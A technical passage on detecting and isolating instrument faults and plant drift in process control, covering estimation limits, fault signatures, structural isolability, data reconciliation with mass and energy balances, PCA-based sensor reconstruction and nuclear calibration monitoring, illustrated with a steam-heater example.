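Engineers usually estimate drifting parameters and biases online by adding them to the model's states, the variables that describe the plant's current condition. In *Intelligent State Estimation for Online Optimizing Control of a Reactor System*, Bagla, Valluru and colleagues state that for linear systems, the number of parameters estimated along with the states cannot exceed the number of measurements. Biases added as extra states count towards the same limit.

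Bagla and colleagues trace the limit to a 2002 paper by Muske and Badgwell, *Disturbance modeling for offset-free linear model predictive control*. That paper concerns controllers that use a model to plan control moves and must bring the plant to its targets despite unmeasured disturbances, which may enter through the plant's inputs, states or outputs.

*Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) sets out the underlying condition. Let x be the vector of nₓ states, y the n_y measurements and d the n_d unknown constants, which may be parameter changes or biases:

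x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + B_d d

y(k) = Cx(k) + C_d d.

The matrices B_d and C_d describe how each unknown affects the states and the readings. Now suppose the estimates of x and d are wrong by δx and δd. The readings never expose this error if it persists unchanged and cancels out of every measurement:

(A − I)δx + B_d δd = 0

Cδx + C_d δd = 0.

These are nₓ + n_y equations in nₓ + n_d unknowns. If n_d is larger than n_y, there are more unknowns than equations, so some invisible error always exists. Constant causes can be told apart only if each changes the steady readings in a different way, and n_y instruments give only n_y steady readings. For the heater at u = 10, the invisible errors satisfy 10δθ + δb = 0, so an estimate of θ that is 0.2 too low can be cancelled by a bias estimate that is 2 °C too high.

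Keeping within the limit does not guarantee that the data can separate drift from a fault. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) adds one constant offset per measurement, exactly the permitted number, but must assume that the plant has no integrating mode. A storage tank has one, because its level stays wherever past flows have left it. A level reading of 3 metres could mean 3 metres of liquid and no bias, or 2.9 metres and a bias of 0.1, and the tank's later readings would be the same in both cases.

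Bagla and colleagues note that the limit may not strictly hold for nonlinear systems. The proof for linear systems assumes that the matrices, and therefore the effects of θ and a sensor bias on the reading, stay fixed. In the heater, θ multiplies u, so its effect changes with the steam flow, while the effect of a bias does not. Readings from one thermometer are therefore enough to estimate both once the flow varies. But Bagla and colleagues add that one cannot estimate with reasonable accuracy every parameter that might change, and their algorithm estimates only those that a diagnosis step has singled out.

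Nonlinearity can also remove information. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that isolation can fail at particular states, where one fault changes the outputs in the same way as a combination of other faults. In the heater, fouling has no effect on the reading when the steam is off.

### Fault signatures

With several instruments, engineers can compute several residuals and note which ones respond to each fault. The pattern of responses is the fault's signature. Suppose the heater has two outlet thermometers, A and B, and a steam flow meter, and that a steam-side energy balance gives an independent estimate of the temperature rise. In the table, 1 means that the fault moves the residual away from zero.

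| Fault | A − model | B − model | A − B | A − steam balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermometer A wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermometer B wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steam flow meter wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is needed to tell all four signatures apart. Without it, fouling and a faulty flow meter have the same signature, however many times the operators repeat the measurements. Even with the last column, the signatures depend on the alarm limits. A small flow-meter error that pushes the first two residuals past their limits, but not the last, looks like fouling.

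Simultaneous faults make matching harder. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) combines the signatures of simultaneous faults by putting a 1 wherever either signature has a 1, and calls a set of signatures strongly isolating if it can distinguish any number of simultaneous faults. The heater's set is not strongly isolating, because fouling together with a fault in A gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and so do simultaneous faults in A and B.

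Milek and Kraus, in *Use of Analytic Redundancy in Fault-Tolerant Sensor Systems*, build each residual to leave out a different variable, so a fault in one variable disturbs every residual except the one that omits it. They simulated a process with ten variables and added an offset to the fifth, and only the residual without the fifth variable stayed low. Their method can also tell an offset from a wrong gain, because an offset gives the reconstructed error a non-zero mean, while a wrong gain makes it follow the variable's value. But they assume that the process itself has no faults. If the heater fouls, the relation between its variables changes, and a method that recognises only sensor faults may report the change as a sensor fault.

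Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera (1996), in *A Probabilistic Model for Sensor Validation*, find a similar pattern when they predict each gas turbine sensor's reading from those of its closest neighbours. If the temperature sensor's wires break, the checks on temperature, power output and fuel all fail, while the check on pressure passes. In their simple model, only a temperature sensor fault produces that set of failures. If faults in two sensors produced the same set, they would be impossible to tell apart.

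The order in which residuals respond can provide further evidence. In a test in *OperAItor*, a biased pressure sensor broke the relation between the readings before the process changed, so the squared prediction error rose first, and the monitor confirmed a fault within a minute. The larger response in T² came about half an hour later, after the controller had acted on the false reading and moved the plant. Even with such evidence, the system's rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in only 14 of 20 test scenarios, though it had one in its top three in all 20.

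### Structural isolability

Engineers can check for some of these ambiguities before they build the plant. *Quantitative Fault Diagnosability Performance of Linear* defines one fault as isolable from another if it can produce observations that the other cannot. This may hold in only one direction. For example, fouling only lowers the heater's response, while a wrong gain can raise or lower the reading. A reading that is 10% high therefore rules out fouling, but one that is 10% low could come from either cause.

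Structural analysis tests isolability using only a list of which variables appear in which equations. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) notes that it needs no parameter values, which makes it useful early in design. The method looks for the overdetermined part of the model, which has more equations than unknowns and is the only part where one equation can be used to check another. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020) defines one fault as structurally isolable from a second if the first fault's equation is still in the overdetermined part of the model after the second fault's equation is removed.

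The heater with one thermometer and a reliable flow meter has two equations, the formula y = θu and the statement that the reading equals the true rise. The true rise is the only unknown, so the equations can be checked against each other and a fault is detectable. But fouling is not isolable from a thermometer fault, because removing the thermometer's equation leaves one equation with one unknown and nothing to check it against. A second thermometer makes fouling isolable from a fault in either thermometer, because the formula can still be checked against one reading when the other is removed.

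When the model updates online, θ is also unknown. A heater with one thermometer then has two equations for two unknowns at any given moment, which leaves no equation to use as a check. With two thermometers, the only check is to compare their readings. This can show that the thermometers disagree, but it provides no evidence of fouling.

More sensors do not always help. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) finds that a turbine's blade-angle system reaches its best structural isolability with measurements of each cylinder's position and the pressure in one of its two chambers. A favourable structural result is only a best case, because the analysis ignores noise and the size of each effect.

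### When a partial answer is enough

Operators may not need to know which explanation of the readings is correct if every explanation that still fits the data calls for the same action. BahooToroody and Abaei (2026), in *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records*, work through a case with two sensors and two plant faults, a fouling cooler and a clogging filter. A deliberate test has shown that each unit of fouling raises sensor 1's reading by 8 and does not affect sensor 2's. Nobody has run such a test for clogging. The rule is to inspect the cooler if fouling exceeds 2 units.

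Sensor 1 is now 11 above normal and sensor 2 is 3 above. Two explanations fit:

| | Effect of one unit of clogging on sensors 1 and 2 | Clogging | Fouling | Inspect the cooler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1, +1 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Second | −7, +1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Both explanations also fit an earlier record of sensor readings 17 and 1 above normal. An independent calibration then shows that clogging never affects sensor 1 more strongly than sensor 2, which rules out the second explanation and limits fouling to at most 1.75 units. The exact amount is still unknown, but no inspection is necessary under any remaining explanation. Clogging rose from 1 unit to 3 under both explanations, so the operators could have trusted that trend even without the calibration.

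Deliberate tests narrow the range of explanations predictably. With three kinds of degradation, BahooToroody and Abaei count nine adjustable numbers before any test. Each kind that engineers introduce on its own, while verifying that the other two are absent, removes two of those numbers. These results are mathematical, use invented numbers, and assume unlimited data and a fixed sensor response to each kind of degradation.

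### Where redundancy comes from

Every successful separation above used redundancy, more than one independent way of knowing the same quantity. The main sources have different strengths:

| Source | What it can settle in the heater | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second thermometer | Whether one thermometer has a bias, drift or wrong gain | Both may have the same fault |
| Steam-side energy balance | The true temperature rise, whether or not the heater has fouled | Errors in steam measurements; unmeasured heat losses |
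| Model based on other sensors | What the thermometer should read | Goes stale as the plant changes |
| Laboratory sample or manual reference check | The instrument's error at the time of the check | Infrequent; the reference may be wrong |
| Deliberate test signal | Bias or fouling | Disturbs production; cannot separate a wrong gain in the measured rise from fouling |
| Known limit on the rate of change | Whether a sudden jump is physically possible | Does not catch slow drift |

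A second instrument is the most direct source of evidence, but if two thermometers disagree, their readings alone do not show which one is wrong. Milek and Kraus suggest using a soft sensor as a third reading to help decide. Extra sensors are not always practical. Ibargüengoytia and colleagues mention that they might weaken the walls of a pressure vessel. For nuclear plants, PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* describes estimates from physical models and neural networks, as well as averages across groups of redundant sensors.

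Laboratory samples and manual checks are slow, but they can still catch the faults that an adaptive model hides best, because those faults develop slowly. If the heater's thermometer drifted by 1 °C every 20 days, a weekly comparison with a reference thermometer accurate to 0.3 °C would expose the error within about two weeks. Laboratory samples can be used to check a composition sensor in the same way. As with the Dow soft sensor, laboratory results used to update a model cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

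### Faults common to several sensors

Comparing sensors with one another cannot reveal an error that they all share. *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks* (2018) describes this limit for blind calibration, which corrects a network of sensors without a trusted reference. Blind calibration can recover the sensors' gains only up to a common factor, and it cannot recover their offsets without further assumptions.

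Nuclear plants had this problem with Rosemount pressure transmitters. Several failed at the Millstone Unit 3 plant between March and October 1987. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the manufacturer found that oil was gradually leaking from the sealed sensing module. NRC (1989) reported that transmitters from certain manufacturing lots were susceptible, and that some drifted slowly in either direction before failing. A 1992 supplement to NRC's *Bulletin 90-01* warned that the leak could go undetected while a transmitter was in service and could affect several transmitters at once. Comparing two transmitters would reveal the drift only if their readings diverged.

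The concern came up again when the company AMS proposed using online monitoring to extend the time between manual calibrations. In a question reproduced in AMS (2021), the regulator pointed out that manual calibration had, in a few cases, found drift in the unsafe direction that online monitoring had missed. The regulator asked for better evidence that undetected drift common to several instruments was not a concern. It approved the method in August 2021, according to AMS.

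Two sensors can share an error even when neither is defective, if both were calibrated from the same wrong source. At Texas City, a second transmitter of the same type, calibrated from the same outdated data sheet, would have shown the same false level. Likewise, if a technician calibrates both of the heater's thermometers against a reference that reads 2 °C low, both will read 2 °C low. The difference between them stays at zero while both depart from the model, just as they would if the heater had fouled. The steam-side balance rules out fouling, but the full signature is now 1, 1, 0, 1, the same as for a faulty steam flow meter. To find the real cause, the technician has to check a thermometer against a reference with a separate calibration history.

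## Checking readings against mass and energy balances

Engineers can catch many instrument faults before the readings reach a learned model. The simplest checks need only the reading itself or a duplicate instrument. Stronger checks use conservation of mass and energy, which provides redundancy without training data.

### Simple rules and what they miss

The limits in this table are examples for the heater's outlet thermometer.

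| Check | Example rule | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Between 10 and 110 °C | Broken wire, reading off the scale | Any fault that leaves the reading plausible |
| Rate of change | At most 3 °C a minute | Spikes, large sudden bias, heavy noise | Slow drift, small bias, most wrong gains, a stuck sensor |
| Frozen value | Some change every 30 minutes | A stuck sensor | Any fault in a reading that still moves |
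| Duplicate instrument | Two thermometers within 1.3 °C | Most large faults in one thermometer | Faults that both share; errors within the limit |

The limit on the difference between duplicate thermometers is three times the standard deviation of that difference. If each thermometer has noise of 0.3 °C, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.42 °C and the limit is about 1.3 °C.

A slow drift passes the first three checks until the reading leaves the permitted range. A drift of 1 °C in 20 days changes the reading by about 0.00003 °C a minute. The frozen-value check can also reject good data. If the plant's database stores a new value only after a noticeable change, a well-controlled temperature looks stuck.

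The level transmitter at Texas City would probably have passed all three checks too. But a mass balance, which compares the flows in and out with the change in level, would have shown that the transmitter's slowly falling reading was wrong, because far more liquid had entered the tower than had left.

### Reconciling readings with the balances

In steady operation, the mass entering a pipe junction or a vessel equals the mass leaving it. The vector x holds the true flows. Each balance is one row of a matrix A, with 1 for a stream that enters, −1 for one that leaves and 0 for the rest, so the balances are Ax = 0. The meters give readings y = x + e, where the errors e average zero and have covariance Σ. If the errors are independent, Σ is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the variances of each meter's error.

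Because of noise, the readings never satisfy the balances exactly. Data reconciliation finds the flows that do, while changing the readings as little as possible:

minimise (y − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − x) subject to Ax = 0.

The factor Σ⁻¹ makes it cheaper to adjust an inaccurate meter's reading than an accurate one's. Solving with Lagrange multipliers gives x = y − ΣAᵀμ for some vector μ, and substituting this into Ax = 0 gives μ. With

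r = Ay and V = AΣAᵀ,

the reconciled flows are

x̂ = y − ΣAᵀV⁻¹r.

Here r is the balance residual, the amount by which each balance fails to close, and V is the covariance that r has when noise is the only error. The global test combines all the balances into one number:

γ = rᵀV⁻¹r.

If the noise is Gaussian and nothing is wrong, γ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per independent balance. Tamhane and Mah (1985) point out in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* that engineers can run this test without reconciling the data first.

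### A stream that splits in two

Suppose a stream metered at 105 kg a minute splits into streams metered at 60 and 40, and each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1. Then A = (1, −1, −1), the balance residual is 105 − 60 − 40 = 5, and its variance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The global statistic is 25/3 = 8.33, above the 5% limit of 3.84 for one balance. Noise alone would produce a value this large about once in 250 tests.

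The inlet meter may read 5 kg a minute too high, or either outlet meter may read 5 kg a minute too low. All three meters may also be right, and the pipe may be leaking 5 kg a minute. Engineers call a large, non-random error of this kind a gross error.

Reconciliation divides the discrepancy equally, giving flows of 103.33, 61.67 and 41.67. If the inlet meter is at fault and the true flows are 100, 60 and 40, this makes two accurate readings worse. *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation* (Stanley, 1993) describes the same smearing in a pipeline with six equally accurate flow meters in a row. If the third reads high by b, reconciliation lowers its reading by 5b/6 and raises the five good readings by b/6 each. Unless engineers remove the gross error first, a model trained on reconciled data would therefore learn from values that contain a small part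 of the error at every good meter.

### Finding the gross error

The measurement test compares each reading's adjustment with the adjustment that noise alone would cause. If aᵢ is the i-th entry of a = y − x̂, then

zᵢ = aᵢ/√Wᵢᵢ, where W = ΣAᵀV⁻¹AΣ.

Without a fault, zᵢ has a standard normal distribution. In the example, every adjustment has a size of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so all three meters have |z| = 2.89. Tamhane and Mah prove that two meters tie whenever their columns in A are multiples of each other. The tie remains even if one meter is known to be less accurate, because its larger adjustment is divided by a larger standard deviation.

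The generalized likelihood ratio test covers leaks as well as meters. Han (2005), in *Multivariate process modelling and monitoring for chemical processes*, sets it out as a comparison between two explanations of r, noise alone or noise plus one specific fault. For each possible fault, let f be the change in r that one unit of the fault causes. For a meter, f is its column in A. For a leak, f has a 1 in the row of the leaking junction and zeros elsewhere. The best estimate of the fault's size, and the amount by which the fault reduces γ, are

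b̂ = fᵀV⁻¹r/(fᵀV⁻¹f)

G = (fᵀV⁻¹r)²/(fᵀV⁻¹f).

The fault with the largest G is the most likely single cause. For independent meters, G equals z², so this test gives the same tie, with G = 8.33 for all three meters and the leak.

A second balance can help distinguish the possible faults. Suppose the stream metered at 60 splits again downstream into two streams with meters of the same accuracy. The second balance residual is 60 minus the total of the two new readings. The matrix V now has 3s on its diagonal and −1s off it, because the meter at 60 enters both balances with opposite signs. The 5% limit for γ rises to 5.99. The table gives G for each possible fault under two sets of downstream readings.

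| Possible fault | New meters total 65, r = (5, −5) | New meters total 60, r = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet meter | 4.17 | 9.38 |
| Meter at 40 | 4.17 | 9.38 |
| Leak at the first split | 4.17 | 9.38 |
| Meter at 60 | 12.5 | 3.13 |
| Either new meter, or a leak at the second split | 4.17 | 1.04 |
| Global statistic γ | 12.5 | 9.38 |

If the new meters total 65, a single error, the meter at 60 reading 5 too low, explains both residuals completely. The values of G for the other faults also exceed 3.84, because one bad reading disturbs all the adjustments, so engineers have to compare the values and not just count how many exceed the limit. If the new meters total 60, they agree with the meter at 60, and the remaining possibilities are a fault in the inlet meter, a fault in the meter at 40 or a leak at the first split. Another meter on the inlet would show whether the inlet reading is right.

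The same logic applies to Stanley's pipeline. A bias in a middle meter upsets the balances on both sides of it, with opposite signs, whereas a leak upsets only one. A bias in the first or last meter also upsets only one balance, so it looks like a leak.

Balances on individual chemicals can supply the extra equations without any new flow meter, if the composition of each stream is known. Tamhane and Mah describe a process unit with two inlets and two outlets. The total mass balance gives |z| = 0.625 for every meter, which does not indicate an error. Separate balances on the three chemicals give |z| = 2.73 and 2.62 for two of the meters, above the limit of 2.49. Testing each of these balances individually still detects no error, because the two errors nearly cancel.

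Physical limits can also help decide between two equally suspect readings. In a second example, an ammonia plant, Tamhane and Mah find |z| = 3.92 for both the hydrogen reading in the feed and another hydrogen reading downstream. Discarding the feed reading and reconciling the rest gives reasonable flows everywhere. Discarding the downstream reading instead gives a hydrogen flow of −273 moles a second, which is impossible, so they attribute the error to the feed reading.

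### Results from industrial equipment

Han tested a balance on a tank of caustic solution at a Canadian pulp mill. The tank supplies six pipes, each with a flow meter and a control valve. Trucks refill it, and no meter measures their deliveries. Han therefore used only the periods between deliveries, when the fall in the tank's level should match the total outflow.

The two did not match. Assuming that the level sensor was accurate, Han estimated a gain for each flow meter. The second meter's gain was 1.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.42 to 2.06, while the intervals for the other five included the correct value of 1. The mill's control engineer confirmed that the mill had recalibrated the second meter for flows of 0 to 15 litres a minute, but that the control system still converted its signal as if the range were 0 to 25. This made its readings 1.67 times the true flow.

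For online monitoring, Han added an equation for each valve that relates its position to the flow through it. A flow meter fault violates both the mass balance and that meter's valve equation, but a fault in a valve's position sensor violates only the valve equation. On 29 May 2003, the mass balance and the fifth valve's equation failed together, so Han concluded that the fifth flow meter was faulty, and the engineer again confirmed it. But a faulty level sensor and a leaking tank both violate only the mass balance, so the scheme cannot tell them apart. In a conference paper on the same tank, Han, Shah and colleagues quote an industrial engineer who called such inventory balances "a struggle even at the best of times".

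*Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) reconciles three daily estimates of each well's oil flow at an offshore field in Norway, from a physical meter, a physics-based model and a learned model. On 13 November 2022, all three estimates for one well failed the measurement test, with statistics of 8.7 for the physics-based model, 5.1 for the learned model and 4.1 for the meter. The physics-based model, which had the largest statistic, was the source of the error, because the well was operating outside the conditions that model covered.

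In January 2023, after a well entered conditions that were rare in the training data, the test detected a learned model's error a day late and then missed it on the following days. Sjulstad and colleagues had set strict significance levels, between 0.01 and 0.0001, to avoid false alarms. They present these cases as selected examples and leave open whether the method improves the flow estimates overall.

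In *Data Reconciliation for Industrial Experiments*, Mazurié and Jardin (2025) deliberately introduced defects into a hydraulic test loop, and reconciliation was effective for the most pronounced ones. It also identified two invalid experiments, initially overlooked, at a test facility for heating and ventilation equipment.

Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen (2026), in *WS - PEMS*, compared ways of finding the faulty reading in a model of an industrial gas turbine. The slowest method removes each reading in turn, reconciles the rest, and picks the reading whose removal lowers the global statistic most. Across 7,200 simulated faults, 92% of the readings it flagged were faulty, compared with 68% for the measurement test, but it took 6.8 seconds per error instead of 0.8. Sorting the readings by the measurement test first, and stopping once the statistic had fallen far enough, gave 85% in 2 seconds. The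 simulated errors ranged up to 400 standard deviations, so these figures may not hold for the early stages of a drift.

### Why balances resist masking

The coefficients 1, −1 and −1 in the flow-splitting example come from conservation of mass, so there is no reason to relearn them as the plant ages. A drifting meter therefore adds its whole error to the balance residual, however slowly it drifts. An offset correction, by contrast, keeps removing part of that error from the residual.

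Suppose the inlet meter starts out accurate and drifts by 0.05 kg a minute each day. The expected balance residual passes its 5% limit of 3.39 kg a minute after 68 days. If engineers average 100 independent sets of readings, the limit falls to 0.34 kg a minute and the drift passes it in about a week. In practice, small permanent differences between the meters restrict how much averaging helps.

An energy balance can also distinguish a faulty thermometer from real plant drift. Suppose the heater's liquid takes up 1,000 kJ a minute for each degree of temperature rise, and each kilogram of steam gives up 2,000 kJ as it condenses. At 20 kg of steam a minute, both sides of the balance equal 40,000 kJ a minute, and the liquid warms by 40 °C. If fouling reduces the rise to 38 °C, the liquid takes up only 38,000 kJ. Some of the steam now leaves without condensing, so the steam also gives up 38,000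 kJ, and the balance still closes. If the heater is clean but the outlet thermometer reads 2 °C low, the calculated heat is 38,000 kJ on the liquid side and 40,000 kJ on the steam side, so the balance does not close.

Balances also hold outside the conditions in the training data, but Stanley notes that a neural network trained only on raw flow readings may not learn the mass balance well enough to extrapolate.

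Engineers can still reintroduce masking by accident. Subtracting the recent average imbalance from each new one is an offset correction. Estimating Σ from the total spread of readings over a long period of drift increases V and makes the test less sensitive. Tamhane and Mah suggest pooling estimates from successive short periods, which keeps most of a slow drift out of Σ.

### Where balances fail

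Each unmeasured flow that engineers calculate uses up one balance. If the meter that reads 40 were missing from the flow-splitting example, the balance would give that stream's flow as 105 − 60 = 45, but no equation would remain to check the other two meters. In general, the number of independent checks is the number of independent balances minus the rank of the columns of A for the unmeasured streams.

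The ammonia plant has 17 equations and 13 unmeasured quantities, which leaves four checks. When Tamhane and Mah left out three equations that describe how one stream divides, only one check remained. Every test then passed, although the hydrogen reading was still wrong. The only hint of a problem was a negative hydrogen flow.

Rosbo and Jul-Rasmussen also had too few equations for the gas turbine, so they added curves that relate pressure, flow and speed in the turbine and compressor. These curves are less certain than conservation laws, so the method treats each one like another measurement. It gives the curve its own standard deviation and penalises departures from the curve instead of enforcing it exactly.

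Unsteady operation also causes imbalances. If a tank sits between the meters in the flow-splitting example and fills at 5 kg a minute, the residual is 5 kg a minute even though every meter is right. Including the change in the tank's contents in the balance fixes this, but then a faulty level sensor becomes another possible cause of any imbalance.

Finally, some coefficients in a balance change as the plant ages. Suppose the heater has no instruments to measure the uncondensed steam, so engineers assume that every kilogram gives up 2,000 kJ. After fouling, the true figure is 1,900 kJ. The calculated heat is still 40,000 kJ on the steam side but 38,000 kJ on the liquid side. A thermometer reading 2 °C low would cause the same imbalance. Updating the coefficient online would remove the imbalance in both cases, so it would hide a faulty thermometer. Han's tank model has similar weak points.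 It assumes a constant density for the caustic solution, and its valve equations change as the valves wear.

The NRC considered these risks when the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, proposed using reconciliation to estimate the flow of feedwater to nuclear plants' steam systems. A more precise flow estimate can justify running a reactor at higher power. In an example from the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, released in August 2023, cutting the uncertainty in reactor power from 2% to 0.6% allows a 3,500-megawatt reactor to run at 3,549 megawatts. If reconciliation underestimates the flow, the reactor could exceed its licensed power without the operators knowing.

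The NRC accepted the method under 11 conditions. The method cannot account for errors in its equations, some of which may rest on assumed equipment efficiencies, so a plant must justify each equation. The plant may not add or drop an equation just because the result looks better. It must also show that it was running steadily and that the instruments' errors are independent, which may not be true if several instruments come from the same manufacturer. The difference between the reconciled and measured flows must stay within a set limit.

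The plant must also validate the result. If it lacks a more accurate flow meter for comparison, it must test the method at a similar plant that has one. It must then estimate its own feedwater flow from instruments other than the feedwater flow meter and check that the estimate and the meter reading agree within their uncertainties.

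## Finding the faulty sensor with a learned model of the other sensors

When engineers cannot write a balance for an instrument, they can use past data to learn how its readings correlate with those of other sensors on the same equipment, and then estimate its reading from theirs. These correlations provide redundancy much as a second instrument does, but only while the plant behaves as it did in the training data.

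### Reconstructing one reading from the rest

PCA gives the simplest estimates of this kind. With z and P as before, the model's estimate of the scaled readings is ẑ = Cz, where C = PPᵀ, and the squared prediction error, SPE, is ‖z − ẑ‖². The estimate for sensor i is

ẑᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼzⱼ.

This sum includes cᵢᵢzᵢ, so part of the sensor's own reading goes into its estimate. To keep a faulty reading out, replace zᵢ with an unknown value z̃ᵢ and require the model to reproduce that value exactly, so that z̃ᵢ equals cᵢᵢz̃ᵢ plus the terms for the other sensors. Solving for z̃ᵢ gives

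z̃ᵢ = Σ cᵢⱼzⱼ/(1 − cᵢᵢ), summed over all j ≠ i.

Lieftucht, Kruger and Irwin, in *Improved Diagnosis of Sensor Faults Using Multivariate Statistics*, prove that this value also minimizes SPE, given the other readings. They credit Dunia and colleagues (1996) with using it to isolate the faulty sensor, by replacing each sensor's reading in turn to find which replacement removes the excess error.

Suppose the heater has a steam flow meter and two outlet thermometers, A and B. The three scaled readings normally move together, so PCA keeps one component with nearly equal weights, and every entry of C is about 1/3. The formula then estimates each reading as the average of the other two. Suppose thermometer A reads 2 °C low, which is one standard deviation, while the other two instruments show their usual averages. The scaled readings are then 0 for steam, −1 for A and 0 for B.

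| Sensor replaced | Replacement value | SPE afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 |
| Steam flow meter | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thermometer A | 0 | 0 |
| Thermometer B | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Only replacing A removes the error. With just the flow meter and one thermometer, the replacement for each reading would come from the other. Replacing either one would bring SPE to zero, so the monitor would detect the fault without isolating it.

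The replacement also changes what counts as a normal SPE. In the three-sensor example, noise contributes to SPE in two independent directions before a replacement and in only one afterwards, so the average SPE of a healthy plant halves and the original limit is too high. The original limit for T² can be too low. Lieftucht and colleagues simulated ten sensors driven by five independent variables and replaced the second sensor's readings in 500 fault-free samples. With the original limits, T² falsely indicated a fault. After a real fault, an engineer who had replaced the correct sensor's readings might take such an alarm as evidence that the fault was elsewhere. Lieftucht and colleagues corrected this by recalculating the covariance matrix, the components and the limits for the replaced sensor.

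### Structured residuals

Qin and Li (1999) proposed designing the comparisons in advance instead of replacing every sensor in turn. A fault of size f in sensor i changes the vector of prediction errors, e = z − ẑ, by f times the i-th column of I − C. For each sensor, they choose a vector of weights wᵢ at right angles to that column and monitor

rᵢ = wᵢᵀe.

A fault in sensor i then has no effect on rᵢ. Many choices of wᵢ may satisfy this condition, and Qin and Li pick one that makes rᵢ as sensitive as possible to faults in the other sensors. The faulty sensor is the one whose residual stays near zero while the other residuals move. Milek and Kraus used the same signature.

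For the heater's three sensors, the structured residuals are differences between pairs of scaled readings. The residual that ignores thermometer A is the steam flow meter's reading minus B's, the one that ignores B is the flow meter's reading minus A's, and the one that ignores the flow meter is A's reading minus B's. If A reads low, only the residual that ignores A stays near zero. These residuals keep their sign, so engineers can smooth them over time to bring out a small, persistent fault.

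### Self-copying and spillover

It may seem easier to pick the sensor with the largest prediction error. But after a fault f in sensor i, the errors change by

(1 − cᵢᵢ)f for the faulty sensor and −cⱼᵢf for a healthy sensor j.

The entry cᵢᵢ measures self-copying, the share of a sensor's fault that appears in its own estimate, and cⱼᵢ measures spillover, the error that the faulty reading introduces into a healthy sensor's estimate. In the ten-sensor simulation, the components that Lieftucht and colleagues list give c₄₄ ≈ 0.69 and c₅₄ ≈ −0.32. A fault of size f in the fourth sensor therefore changes the prediction errors of both that sensor and the healthy fifth sensor by about 0.32f, so noise determines which has the larger error.

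Reconstruction works better in this case. Replacing sensor j lowers SPE by eⱼ²/(1 − cⱼⱼ). Without noise, the reduction is (1 − cᵢᵢ)f² for the faulty sensor and cⱼᵢ²f²/(1 − cⱼⱼ) for a healthy one. The second is never larger than the first, because C is a projection and so its entries satisfy cⱼᵢ² ≤ (1 − cᵢᵢ)(1 − cⱼⱼ). In the simulation, replacing the fourth sensor lowers SPE by about 0.32f², while replacing the fifth lowers it by only 0.23f². This result requires a linear model and a single fault that is large compared with the noise.

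Autoassociative neural networks extend PCA to nonlinear relationships. Engineers train such a network to reproduce the readings it receives. The network could do this perfectly by copying each input to its output, but then every residual would be zero, even when a sensor was faulty. Engineers usually prevent this with a bottleneck, a middle layer with fewer units than there are sensors, which forces the network to use the correlations between sensors. Fu and Yan (2024), in *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection*, point out that the bottleneck also discards information and makes the estimates worse.

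### Calibration monitoring in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have traditionally calibrated their safety instruments by hand at every refuelling outage. Fewer than 5% of these instruments need correction, according to *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a series that University of Tennessee researchers wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2000, the NRC accepted the general idea of using online monitoring to decide which instruments to calibrate, but it set 14 requirements and endorsed no particular algorithm. Under the proposed scheme, technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group at every outage, and no sensor would go more than eight years without calibration.

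The volume of case studies, from 2008, tests autoassociative kernel regression, which resembles several commercial products. The method fits no equation. It stores healthy past readings X₁, X₂ and so on, each a vector with one entry per sensor, and compares every new vector x with them:

wₖ = exp(−‖x − Xₖ‖²/(2h²))

x̂ = Σ wₖXₖ/Σ wₖ.

The estimate x̂ is a weighted average of past states, with the most weight on those most similar to the present state. The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

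The researchers used data from a reactor running at high power and stored 500 of 30,000 vectors. They then artificially shifted each sensor's reading and measured how far the estimates followed. One model covered three redundant level sensors on the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the reactor coolant's pressure, and the other covered nine flow and pressure sensors. In the table, a self-copying value of 1 means the estimate follows the fault completely.

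| Model | Self-copying | Spillover | Smallest detectable drift, % of sensor span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three level sensors | 0.43–0.71 | 0.27–0.36 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Nine flow and pressure sensors | 0.08–0.71 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.09–3.6 |

With self-copying of 0.71, the residual contains only 29% of the fault. On the heater's thermometer, an error of 2 °C would leave a residual of about 0.6 °C. The model copies part of the fault because it uses the faulty reading to search for similar past states. If one of three level sensors reads low, the most similar past states are ones where all three read somewhat low. This lowers the estimates for the two healthy sensors as well as the faulty one.

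The general goal for this kind of monitoring is to detect drifts as small as 1% of span. For five of the nine flow and pressure sensors, the smallest detectable drift was larger than that. The researchers concluded that such sensors may not be good candidates for longer calibration intervals.

The method also needs clean training data. When the researchers added outliers at 30 points in the level model's training data, the third sensor's 95% uncertainty range, estimated by resampling, contained only 26% of the later residuals, compared with nearly 100% before. After the same treatment, the nine-sensor model's ranges still contained at least 97% of the residuals for every sensor, because more inputs gave it more redundancy for correcting the bad points.

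### A bank of filters with a proven limit on spillover

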